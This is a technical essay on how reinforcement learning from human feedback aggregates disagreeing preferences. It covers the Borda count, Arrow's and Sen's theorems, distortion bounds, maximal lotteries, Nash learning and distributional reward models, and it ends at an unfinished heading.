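*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. A colour gets one point for each person who prefers it in each pairwise comparison, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five rank blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make blue the winner by three votes to two.

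The paper presents this as a defect, and many people would agree. But red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people like blue least. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring replies that do well against many alternatives over replies with narrower majority support, and as ranking polarising replies lower. That is reasonable to want in an assistant that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people.

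The Borda count also has a statistical defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context only adds random noise, independently and in the same way for every reply, the fitted order matches the order of average utility. So when annotators basically agree and sometimes make mistakes, the Borda count gives the ranking a developer would want. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. The researchers warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, even though doing so would have given the better result in the college example.

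Critics complain that the same property favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated an extreme case with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while options from 0.8 up were worth twice their number to half of the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores. An option worth 0.5 to everyone has a Borda score of 0.6, while one worth 1.9 to half the population and nothing to the rest scores only about 0.53, although its average value is nearly twice as high. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the related criticism that the Borda count can give too little weight to an intense majority preference and too much to broad second-choice support.

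Whether this is a fault depends on the prompt, but standard training applies the same rule regardless. A poem that nobody minds is probably a poor one. But when a frightened user asks about a symptom, it may matter more to avoid a reply that a large minority finds unacceptable than to please the majority.

The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the cycle of a hundred people, A leads, and the 33 people who rank B first rank A last. If six of them claimed to prefer C to B, C's score would rise to 0.515 and overtake A's, giving those six their second choice instead of their last. Annotators rarely know how close the result is or how others are answering, so misreporting is a bigger concern for a public consultation with organised groups than for ordinary paid annotation.

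### A near-copy can change the winner

A reply's Borda score depends on which other replies are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of A to the three replies in the cycle, perhaps the same advice with one adjective changed. Everyone ranks the copy right next to A, half of them just above it and half just below.

| Reply | Borda score before | Borda score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
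| Near-copy of A | – | 0.51 |
| B | 0.505 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.485 | 0.54 |

C moves from last place to first, although nobody has changed their mind. The copy of A adds an opponent that C usually beats and B usually loses to. The same reversal would happen without a copy if A appeared twice as often as B or C in the comparisons.

Language models produce many wordings of the same few answers, so near-copies are hard to avoid. A developer can find and merge exact duplicates more easily than paraphrases. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends on which model wrote the replies and how the developer filtered them, so the ranking can also depend on the model and the filtering.

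Procaccia and colleagues formalize this as a requirement that adding a reply very similar to an existing one should give the two nearly equal rewards and barely change the others. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement and propose a weighted version that meets it. Each reply's weight is the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the pool. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. In one of their examples, the replies are three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth point close to the last corner, those two points' weights sum to 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly. If A and its copy similarly shared A's original weight in the cycle, A would rank first again.

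The researchers tested the standard and weighted fits on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but left the average rewards roughly the same under the weighted fit. The researchers chose this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

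The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. The researchers represent each text as an embedding and use the distance between embeddings, along with an assumed range of possible replies. Their guarantee requires people's preferences to change only gradually as that distance grows. But two replies can share nearly all their words and differ in one that changes the meaning, such as "not". Ghafouri and colleagues encountered this problem with the PluriHarms prompts. If a similarity measure treats a real alternative as a copy, the weighted fit will give it too little influence.

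### Taking the majority label first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce each pair's answers to a majority label before fitting the reward model. The voting rule then becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many alternatives each one beats rather than by the share of people who prefer it.

With majority labels, blue beats both other colours in the colour example and comes first, so a colour that most people rank first can no longer lose. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe standard RLHF as producing a "majoritarian compromise". This is accurate when there are only two replies, because the reply with the higher Borda score is also the majority's choice. With three or more, it describes training on majority labels better than training on individual answers.

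In the cycle, A, B and C each win one comparison, so the fit gives them equal rewards. This loses the small differences between their Borda scores and the size of every majority. The near-copy is still a problem because it gives C a second win, while A and B have one each.

Many datasets have only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities in that case, but the recorded "majority" for each pair is then only one person's answer.

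### A reply that everyone prefers can score lower

If each reply's reward can be set separately, a reply that everyone prefers to another will always score higher, because it does at least as well against every alternative. This guarantee can fail when a reward model computes scores from features that replies share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which score a reply by a weighted sum of its features.

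The proof uses six replies with two features. For example, the features could be directness and use of sources, and there could be a hundred annotators.

| Reply | Directness | Use of sources |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| P* | 1.9 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| Q* | 0.9 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| R* | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty annotators like directness but care three times as much about sources. The other forty dislike directness and don't care about sources. All hundred prefer R* to R, the sixty because of its sources and the forty because it is less direct.

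Annotators split 60 to 40 on all fifteen pairs of replies except R* against R. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives directness a weight of about 0.22 and sources about 0.09. R scores 0 and R* scores about −0.02, so the model ranks R above R*, although every annotator prefers R*. P and Q differ only in directness, while Q and R differ in both features, yet annotators split the same way on both pairs, so giving sources more weight would do little to improve the fit. R* and R are also so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the training loss.

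Ge and colleagues show that this can happen with a broad family of fitting methods, not just Bradley–Terry. Training on majority labels makes a linear model follow the majority ranking whenever one exists and the model can represent it. This doesn't fix the problem, because any linear method that uses only majorities can still contradict a unanimous preference.

The result proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. Unanimity is also rare in practice, and the proof assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. These points only partly defend standard training, because Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the failure to richer reward models. Ge and colleagues construct a linear method that respects both unanimous preferences and any majority ranking the model can represent. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear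 Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another that violated the two principles less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data.

### From a small gap to a single answer

Policy training ideally multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales, so a large β can turn even nearly flat rewards into a strong preference. If A, B and C start out equally likely, the rewards from the cycle lead to these policies:

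| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| 100 | 79% | 21% | 0.1% |

Without a penalty for moving away from the old policy, the model would always give the reply with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also points out. In this example that reply is A, although 65 of the hundred people would rather have C. The near-copy also has a larger effect after this step. With β at 10, adding the near-copy to the comparisons raises the probability of C from 21% to 70%, assuming A and its copy share A's old probability.

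*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two replies and the reward model captures that split exactly, a model trained without a penalty still gives the majority's reply every time.

The penalty prevents that but introduces a different bias, because the new policy depends on the old one even when the reward model is perfectly accurate and β is 1. If the old policy favours A over B by 99 to 1 and 60% of people prefer B, the new policy still gives A about 98.5% of the time. It would match the 60–40 split only if the old policy had been equally likely to give either reply. Collapse onto one answer can therefore reflect the old model's habits as well as the majority's view.

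Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two replies to each prompt and compared their probabilities before preference training. One reply was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and as the researchers suggest, a longer text is usually less likely simply because it contains more words. A model could express a minority view often, even if it had thousands of ways to word it and each was extremely unlikely. The experiment shows that the two probability scales don't match, but it is much weaker evidence about whether opinions disappear.

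Their remedy replaces most of the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy gives replies in the proportions implied by their rewards. Their measure of mismatch between the policy and the reward model fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's replies also more than doubled in average length, so more than the balance of its answers changed. The method matches the policy to the reward model rather than to the public. In the cycle, the rewards are nearly equal however large the majorities are, so even a perfect match would give each reply about a third of the time.

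Equal rewards may not be enough to keep several answers in use either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training in which every reply either passes or fails, and argues that with a weak penalty a model will tend to concentrate on a few passing replies. A model that writes one word at a time can learn a single good reply much more easily than it can learn to spread its probability correctly over all the good ones. Preference training uses graded scores, so the argument doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a model could drop one of two equally popular answers just because the other was easier to learn.

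## What can no method of aggregation achieve?

Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of one reply can change which reply wins, and majority labels can leave three replies tied. Other voting rules have faults too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings can meet all of a short list of modest conditions.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of some options and return one collective ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

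| Condition | What it requires | A case with model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings | The developer can't reject annotators' rankings because they form a majority cycle |
| Ordering | The collective ranking is complete and has no cycles | If a blunt reply ranks above a reassuring one, and that one above a refusal, the blunt reply ranks above the refusal |
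| Unanimity | An option that everyone prefers to another ranks above it | If every annotator prefers the reply without a false claim, it ranks above the one with the claim |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two | What annotators think of the refusal can't affect whether the blunt reply ranks above the reassuring one |
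| No dictator | Nobody's preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks | The result isn't always the lead developer's ranking |

Familiar rules each violate at least one condition. Majority voting can produce a cycle, and a linear reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. The Borda count violates independence. Under that rule, in the example of a hundred people whose majority preferences form a cycle, reply C overtook A when six people switched their order of B and C, although nobody changed how they ranked A against C. Always copying the lead developer's preferences meets every condition except the last.

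The same cycle helps to explain why the theorem is true. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever every member of the group does. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose the 35 people who rank the replies A, B, C and the 33 who rank them B, C, A together form a smaller decisive group. All 68 prefer B to C, so the collective ranking must put B above C.

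If A also ranks above C, the 35 have prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else prefers A to C. If A doesn't rank above C, then B must rank above A, which only the 33 wanted. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair. Independence and unanimity then imply that this group is decisive on every pair. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive group until it contains one person, the dictator.

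A developer may not need a full ranking, since a system gives one reply at a time. But Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner or a set of acceptable options.

### Which conditions could training relax?

For some prompts, the rule doesn't have to work for every combination of rankings. If replies differ only in bluntness, and each annotator likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal bluntness, majority voting among an odd number of annotators meets the other four conditions. But replies to contested prompts usually differ in more than one way.

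A developer can also ask people to score each reply, not just rank them, and then add up the scores. The totals can't form a cycle, and the order of two replies depends only on the scores of those two. But adding scores assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Two of the psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health, for example, plainly used the same scale differently. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 100 doesn't solve this, because someone's opinion of a third reply could then change their scores for the other two.

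Language models can also randomise their replies. One rule draws an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite reply. In the cycle, it gives A 35% of the time, B 33% and C 32%. Each of the 100 annotators has a 1% chance of deciding, and the rule never gives a reply if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. However, if 99 annotators consider a reply dangerous and the other ranks it first, users will still get it 1% of the time.

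A system can give different users different replies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user who prefer opposite replies. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same reply or mixture of replies yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite yields 1. Tailoring replies in this way suits disagreements about length or tone, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should help with something that could hurt other people, because those people have a stake in the answer too.

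### Does this rule out universal alignment?

Mishra (2023) concludes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically through RLHF, and that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Only the claim about voting rules rests on Arrow's theorem.

That claim is too strong if it means that developers have no fair rule. Mishra equates democratic norms with treating every annotator equally, which the Borda count does. Arrow's theorem implies that the Borda count has some fault, but a developer can still have good reasons to prefer it to other rules.

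Mishra is right that reasonable rules can disagree. In his example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if the developer counts only first choices. If the developer instead eliminates output 3 and counts its supporters' second choices, output 1 wins with 55%. Mishra attributes these results to the wrong rules, but two companies could still train different models on the same feedback. This is a good reason to publish the voting rule, as he recommends, and it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

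The claim about universal alignment comes from a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over a pair of options that concerns only that person.

Mishra illustrates this with two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The rankings in the paper don't actually produce a contradiction, because choosing "isn't fascist" violates neither annotator's rights and no unanimous preference. They would if the first annotator ranked the statements "complicated", "fascist", "isn't fascist" and the second ranked them "fascist", "isn't fascist", "complicated". If the first has the final say between "fascist" and "complicated", "fascist" is ruled out. If the second has the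 final say between "complicated" and "isn't fascist", "complicated" is ruled out. Both prefer "fascist" to "isn't fascist", which rules out "isn't fascist" and leaves no statement to choose.

Sen's theorem is sound, but it shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. Mishra goes well beyond it in concluding that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The problem also isn't specific to RLHF, since a committee writing rules by hand would face it too. If each user gets their own reply and nobody minds what other people get, everyone can have their way on private matters. The conflict returns when people care what an assistant tells others, as they often do about politics.

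### When consistent people produce an inconsistent policy

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but a developer can also ask people to accept or reject statements. Suppose three people vote on whether an assistant should refuse a particular request:

| | This request is risky | Risky requests should be refused | This request should be refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
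| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent. Ben sees a risk but doesn't think risk is enough to justify refusing. Chloe accepts the rule but thinks the request is harmless. Yet a majority accepts each of two statements that together require a refusal, and a majority also rejects the refusal. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their result applies to two or more people voting on at least two independent statements and a third that connects them logically, such as "if the first is true, so is the second". No rule can do all of the following:

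- accept every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments
- treat all the people equally
- decide each statement only from the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement
- always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments

One way to avoid the inconsistency is to accept a claim only if more than two thirds of people support it. No consistent person can accept that the request is risky, that risky requests should be refused, and that this one shouldn't be. Each person must reject at least one of these claims, so the three can't all have more than two-thirds support. But in this example each has exactly two-thirds support, so the rule would accept none of them and leave the developer without an answer.

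The other option is to let some votes determine the rest. If the developer asks only about the principle and the risk, the assistant refuses, but if the developer asks only about the case, as in pairwise comparisons, it complies. Choosing between voting on principles and voting on cases can therefore change what the system does, even if the same people vote with the same views.

Voting on principles gives the developer reasons that apply to new requests and that outsiders can challenge. In this case, though, it makes the assistant refuse a request that two of the three people think it should accept. The result also depends on who applies the principle. In Constitutional AI, people might approve the rule about risky requests, but a language model would judge whether this request is risky. If the model judged, like Chloe, that it isn't, the assistant would comply.

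Voting on cases lets people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. But the votes don't show that Ben and Chloe have opposite reasons, so a developer could easily generalise wrongly from them. For example, if the next request is plainly dangerous, Chloe will want the AI to refuse, but Ben may not.

If the statements have correct answers, the better method depends on whether a missed refusal or a needless one is worse. Suppose the three people judge each of the first two statements independently and are right 80% of the time. If both statements are true, so the assistant should refuse, voting on the statements makes it refuse 80% of the time and voting on the case 70%. If the rule is right but the request is harmless, voting on the statements makes it refuse needlessly 9% of the time and voting on the case 7%.

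A sensible compromise is to ask about risk and about the rule separately, since evidence can settle only the first.

### Why comparisons don't reveal average welfare

Knowing how strongly people feel would help a developer get around Arrow's theorem, but standard training collects comparisons instead. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, comparisons carry some information about strength, because people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. But the developer loses much of this information by pooling one answer from each of many people.

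Imagine two populations that compare replies A and B:

- In one population, everyone likes A better by 0.4 points.
- In the other, 82% of people like A better by 1 point and 18% like B better by 10 points.

In both populations, people choose A about 60% of the time, and a slight adjustment would make the two rates exactly equal. But choosing A raises average welfare by 0.4 points in the first population and lowers it by almost a point in the second. Asking a million more people would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

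The cause is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who likes B better by 5 points already chooses it 99.3% of the time, so doubling the strength of that preference barely changes how often they choose B. Halpern and colleagues explain that average welfare is hidden in this way unless the chance of choosing a reply rises linearly with the strength of the preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that standard RLHF cannot always find the policy with the highest average reward. If it did, one could work out people's average rewards from that policy, which is impossible with anonymous comparisons.

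### How much welfare can a method lose?

A method could still do reasonably well without identifying the best reply. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility / average utility under the method)

The maximum is over all possible populations, and each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1. A method with a distortion of 1 delivers all of the achievable welfare for every population, while one with a distortion of 5 delivers only a fifth of it for some population.

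Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with the gap between the two replies' utilities multiplied by η, the sharpness of people's choices. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many possible replies. For large η, this is about η/2. Standard reward learning picks the reply with the highest Borda score if nothing keeps the policy close to the old one. Its distortion is at most D², which is of order η², and for large η it is at least about η.

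| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing the better reply when utilities are 1 and 0 | Best guarantee any rule can give (D) | Upper bound for standard reward learning (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. When η is small, people often pick the reply they like less, and the frequency of those picks shows how weak their preference is. As η grows, even a mild preference produces nearly the same answer every time, so the developer learns how people rank the replies but little about how strongly they prefer one to another.

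The proof that no rule can do better uses a population in which every comparison between replies splits 50–50. With η at 10, this happens if about 32% of people get a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the others, while the remaining 68% get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The special reply has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the others, but no rule can identify it from the comparisons. With hundreds of replies, guessing would nearly always miss it, and people would get less than a quarter of the achievable welfare.

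Training towards a maximal lottery achieves the best possible guarantee, even with a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Standard reward learning can do much worse with that penalty, and Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which its distortion grows exponentially with η. Most of the comparisons involve one popular reply that the old policy almost never gives, and the penalty keeps that reply rare. The choice is therefore between two other replies, whose scores depend mainly on how they did against the popular one. Training favours the reply that a tiny minority loves over one that benefits most people slightly.

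This result depends on having people compare replies that the model rarely writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the result for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It focuses on the mismatch between the replies in the training data and the replies the model would give before RLHF. Developers can reduce this mismatch by asking people to compare the model's own outputs.

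Typical losses may also be far smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 when everyone faced the same probabilities of getting each coffee, and 1.08 when the probabilities could vary by group. These losses are modest, though coffee is a mild test. The researchers also prove that tailoring replies to users doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if what the system knows about users is unrelated to what they want.

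### What a second answer reveals

Asking each person a second question can recover some of the missing information. The simplest version repeats the same question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a single even split is compatible with very different populations:

| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Two strangers give different answers | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Would answer "neither" if allowed |
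|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has an answer, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives conflicting answers provably measures how much of the disagreement lasts. For example, people gave their usual answer to the contested kidney comparisons about 87% of the time. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same comparison would conflict about 23% of the time, while answers from two strangers would conflict about 50% of the time if people were evenly split. By this measure, slightly more than half of the disagreement would last.

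Asking the same question twice can't distinguish random answers from forced ones, so the developer also has to offer "neither" as an answer. The method also assumes that people's views stay the same and that their two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like firm opinions. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that fit these assumptions.

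Asking each person a second, different question can reveal what people disagree about. Suppose that in one population, half the people want blunt replies and half want gentle ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long replies and half want short ones, and nobody cares about bluntness. A developer asks everyone to choose between a long, blunt reply and a short, gentle one, then between a short, blunt reply and a long, gentle one. Both questions split 50–50 in both populations. But in the first population, each person picks either the blunt reply both times or the gentle reply both times, while in the second, each person picks one blunt reply and one gentle one. The developer can tell the populations apart only by knowing which two answers came from the same person.

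Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in a population, so a developer could maximise average welfare or give extra weight to people who would be badly served. One graded answer per person, recording whether they strongly prefer a reply, is also enough for almost any definition of "strongly". These results require three assumptions:

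- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features.
- Everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody simply cares more than anyone else.
- The developer can find a pair of replies that differ in any chosen combination of features. For graded answers, the size of the difference must also be right.

Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person identifies average welfare. The example of the two populations doesn't contradict this, because it relied on 18% of people caring ten times as much as the rest, which the second assumption excludes. In practice, developers can't easily check whether people care equally. Ge and colleagues also find that learning the full distribution from two comparisons per person takes more respondents than learning only the average and the spread.

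Collecting a second comparison from each person isn't enough if the training method ignores who gave it. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, the limit of about η/2 still applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a reply that loses every head-to-head vote. The Borda count is one such rule. To beat the limit, a developer would sometimes have to favour such a reply because a minority values it so highly. More information would make that choice possible, but the developer would still have to justify it to the majority.

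## How can training keep disagreement instead of averaging it?

Standard training combines people's preferences into one score per reply, then pushes the model towards the highest-scoring replies. Developers can avoid this by training directly on comparisons, learning a range of scores for each reply, or learning several reward functions, up to one for each user. These methods keep different kinds of disagreement. When 60% of people prefer one of two replies and 40% prefer the other, models trained with some of these methods still give the majority's reply every time.

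### Choosing by lottery

In the majority cycle of a hundred people, every reply loses to another by roughly two to one. A developer who doesn't want to pick a single reply can randomise using a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over replies that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin between two replies is the percentage of people who prefer one minus the percentage who prefer the other.

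When three replies form a cycle, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Reply | Margin between the other two replies | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C by 36 points | 36% |
| B | C beats A by 30 points | 30% |
| C | A beats B by 34 points | 34% |

Against a rival policy that always gives A, the lottery ties when it gives A, loses by 34 points when it gives B, and wins by 30 points when it gives C. Its expected margin is 0.30 × (−34) + 0.34 × 30 = 0. The expected margin is also zero against a rival that always gives B (0.36 × 34 − 0.34 × 36) or always gives C (0.30 × 36 − 0.36 × 30). If a rival mixes the three replies, the expected margin is an average of these zeros, so that rival can't win either.

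Under the Borda count, a near-copy of A moved C from last place to first. Under the maximal lottery, A and its copy would share the 36%, and B and C would keep their probabilities. But Halpern and colleagues point out that any inexact copy, however close, can change the lottery. For example, if A and B tie and a reworded A wins 51% of comparisons against each, the reworded version gets all the probability.

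*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. This is a serious argument for using them, but they aren't designed to represent minorities. If one reply beats every other in head-to-head votes, the maximal lottery always gives that reply, even if it wins each vote by only 51 to 49. It uses several replies only when majorities conflict or tie.

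### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train a language model towards such a lottery. The developer fits a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes a prompt and two replies, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Because it doesn't score replies individually, it can represent a cycle.

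The developer then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(a reply from π is preferred to a reply from π′)

This is a game between two players who each choose a policy and try to win comparisons. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. If nothing keeps the policy close to the old one, the equilibrium for each prompt is a maximal lottery.

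In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train one model against itself. They sample several replies from the current policy, compare every pair, and reward each reply by the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C wins 60% of the time against a random reply from this policy, A wins 50% and B wins 38%, so training makes C more common. Once C is common, B does well, and once B is common, A does. The policy can keep cycling, but Swamy and colleagues prove that its average over training approaches the equilibrium.

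Storing or averaging many versions of a large language model is awkward. Munos and colleagues avoid this by having the model play against a blend of its current and initial policies, and they prove that in an idealised setting the final policy itself converges. A parameter controls the blend, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes its two extremes as pure self-play and play against a fixed opponent. Comparing pairs also takes more work than scoring replies, since eight replies need eight scores but form 28 pairs.

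*Jackpot!* tests the approach on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. When three of five simulated people ranked blue first, self-play chose blue almost every time, but RLHF chose red, the Borda winner. These results match the theory, but the task had only one prompt and three one-word answers. Errors in the preference model could matter much more for a real assistant, which has to learn preferences over a vast number of replies.

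Advocates of Nash learning sometimes overstate what it can do. When a population is split evenly between two replies, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same reply. If sampling error makes the preference model estimate 50.1% instead of 50%, the only equilibrium is to give the apparent winner every time. Yet Swamy and colleagues use an even split to motivate their method, because a small error in a reward model would leave half the population unsatisfied. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium shifts smoothly as the population changes, which is true of their example, where preferences form a cycle, but not of a close vote between two replies.

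A penalty for moving away from the old policy makes the result less extreme. If two replies start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium policy gives A 73% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and almost always with a weight of 0.01. The developer's choice of penalty weight therefore determines how often the minority's reply appears.

### What the welfare guarantee covers

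Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion, the worst-case ratio of achievable to delivered welfare, when each person answers one comparison. Gölz and colleagues give a short proof. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including the policy that would maximise average utility. A policy that delivers far less utility than its rival couldn't win that often. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a choice sharpness of 10, the bound is roughly

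win rate − 0.5 ≤ 2.5 × (the policy's average utility) − 0.5 × (the rival's average utility)

Since the left side is at least zero, the rival's average utility is at most five times the policy's. Standard reward learning scores each reply against a random alternative, so the same argument has to use the bound twice, which weakens the guarantee from a factor of 5 to a factor of 25.

The guarantee applies to the population's average, so a policy can meet it and still ignore a minority completely. In the college example, a chatbot trained with Nash learning would never mention the Pell Grant, because most users would rather not read about it.

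### Is it fair to randomise?

Even when a lottery is the right summary of public opinion, it may give two users who ask the same question in the same situation different advice purely by chance. People sometimes accept chance as fair, as many did when McElfresh and colleagues let them flip a coin to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. But those patients could not be treated alike because there was only one kidney, whereas an assistant can easily give both users the same reply.

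The best defence of the lottery is that for any fixed reply in the cycle, about two thirds of respondents prefer one particular alternative. No alternative has that kind of majority over the lottery. Respondents could accept this reason, but it does little for a user who happened to get the worse advice.

Randomising is harmless, even welcome, when people ask for a poem or gift ideas, but it works badly for refusals. If a lottery gives a 34% chance of helping with a risky request, someone who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting help at least once. A developer could prevent this by drawing once for each user and question and keeping the result, though different users would still get different answers.

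### A spread of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who applied the Borda result to human feedback, proposed distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of one number. In a simple version, it outputs a mean and a spread (a standard deviation), and the chance that someone prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's:

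P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The developer chooses the means and spreads that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

Telling a contested reply from an average one takes comparisons with more than one other reply. For example, two replies might both have a mean score of 1 and be compared with other replies that people agree about, each with a spread of 0.2.

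| Opponent | Win rate of a reply with spread 0.2 | Win rate of a reply with spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reply, mean −1 | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| Middling reply, mean 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong reply, mean 3 | Under 0.1% | 16% |

A contested reply sometimes loses to replies that most people consider weak and sometimes beats replies that most consider strong. A Bradley–Terry model would give it the same score as a reply that people agree is average if both were compared with weak and strong replies equally often. A model that estimates a spread of scores for each reply can help a developer find the contested cases and, for instance, collect more answers or offer users a choice. The signal is useful but weak, since the models of this kind that Zhang and colleagues proposed were only modestly better than guessing at identifying contested pairs.

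A large spread may mean that people disagree, that one person wavers, or that the prompt is ambiguous, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which. The formula also draws the two scores independently, so the model can't represent the fact that the same people dislike both contested replies.

The developer must still decide how to train the policy on the distribution. Training on the mean reduces the distribution to a single score again. Training on a low percentile makes the system cautious about contested replies. In the example, the 5th percentile is 0.67 for the uncontested reply and −2.29 for the contested one. This caution is useful when a minority considers a reply dangerous. It doesn't help a minority that needs a reply most people dislike, such as the students who would benefit from reading about the Pell Grant, because it lowers that reply's score further.

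### Protecting the worst-off group

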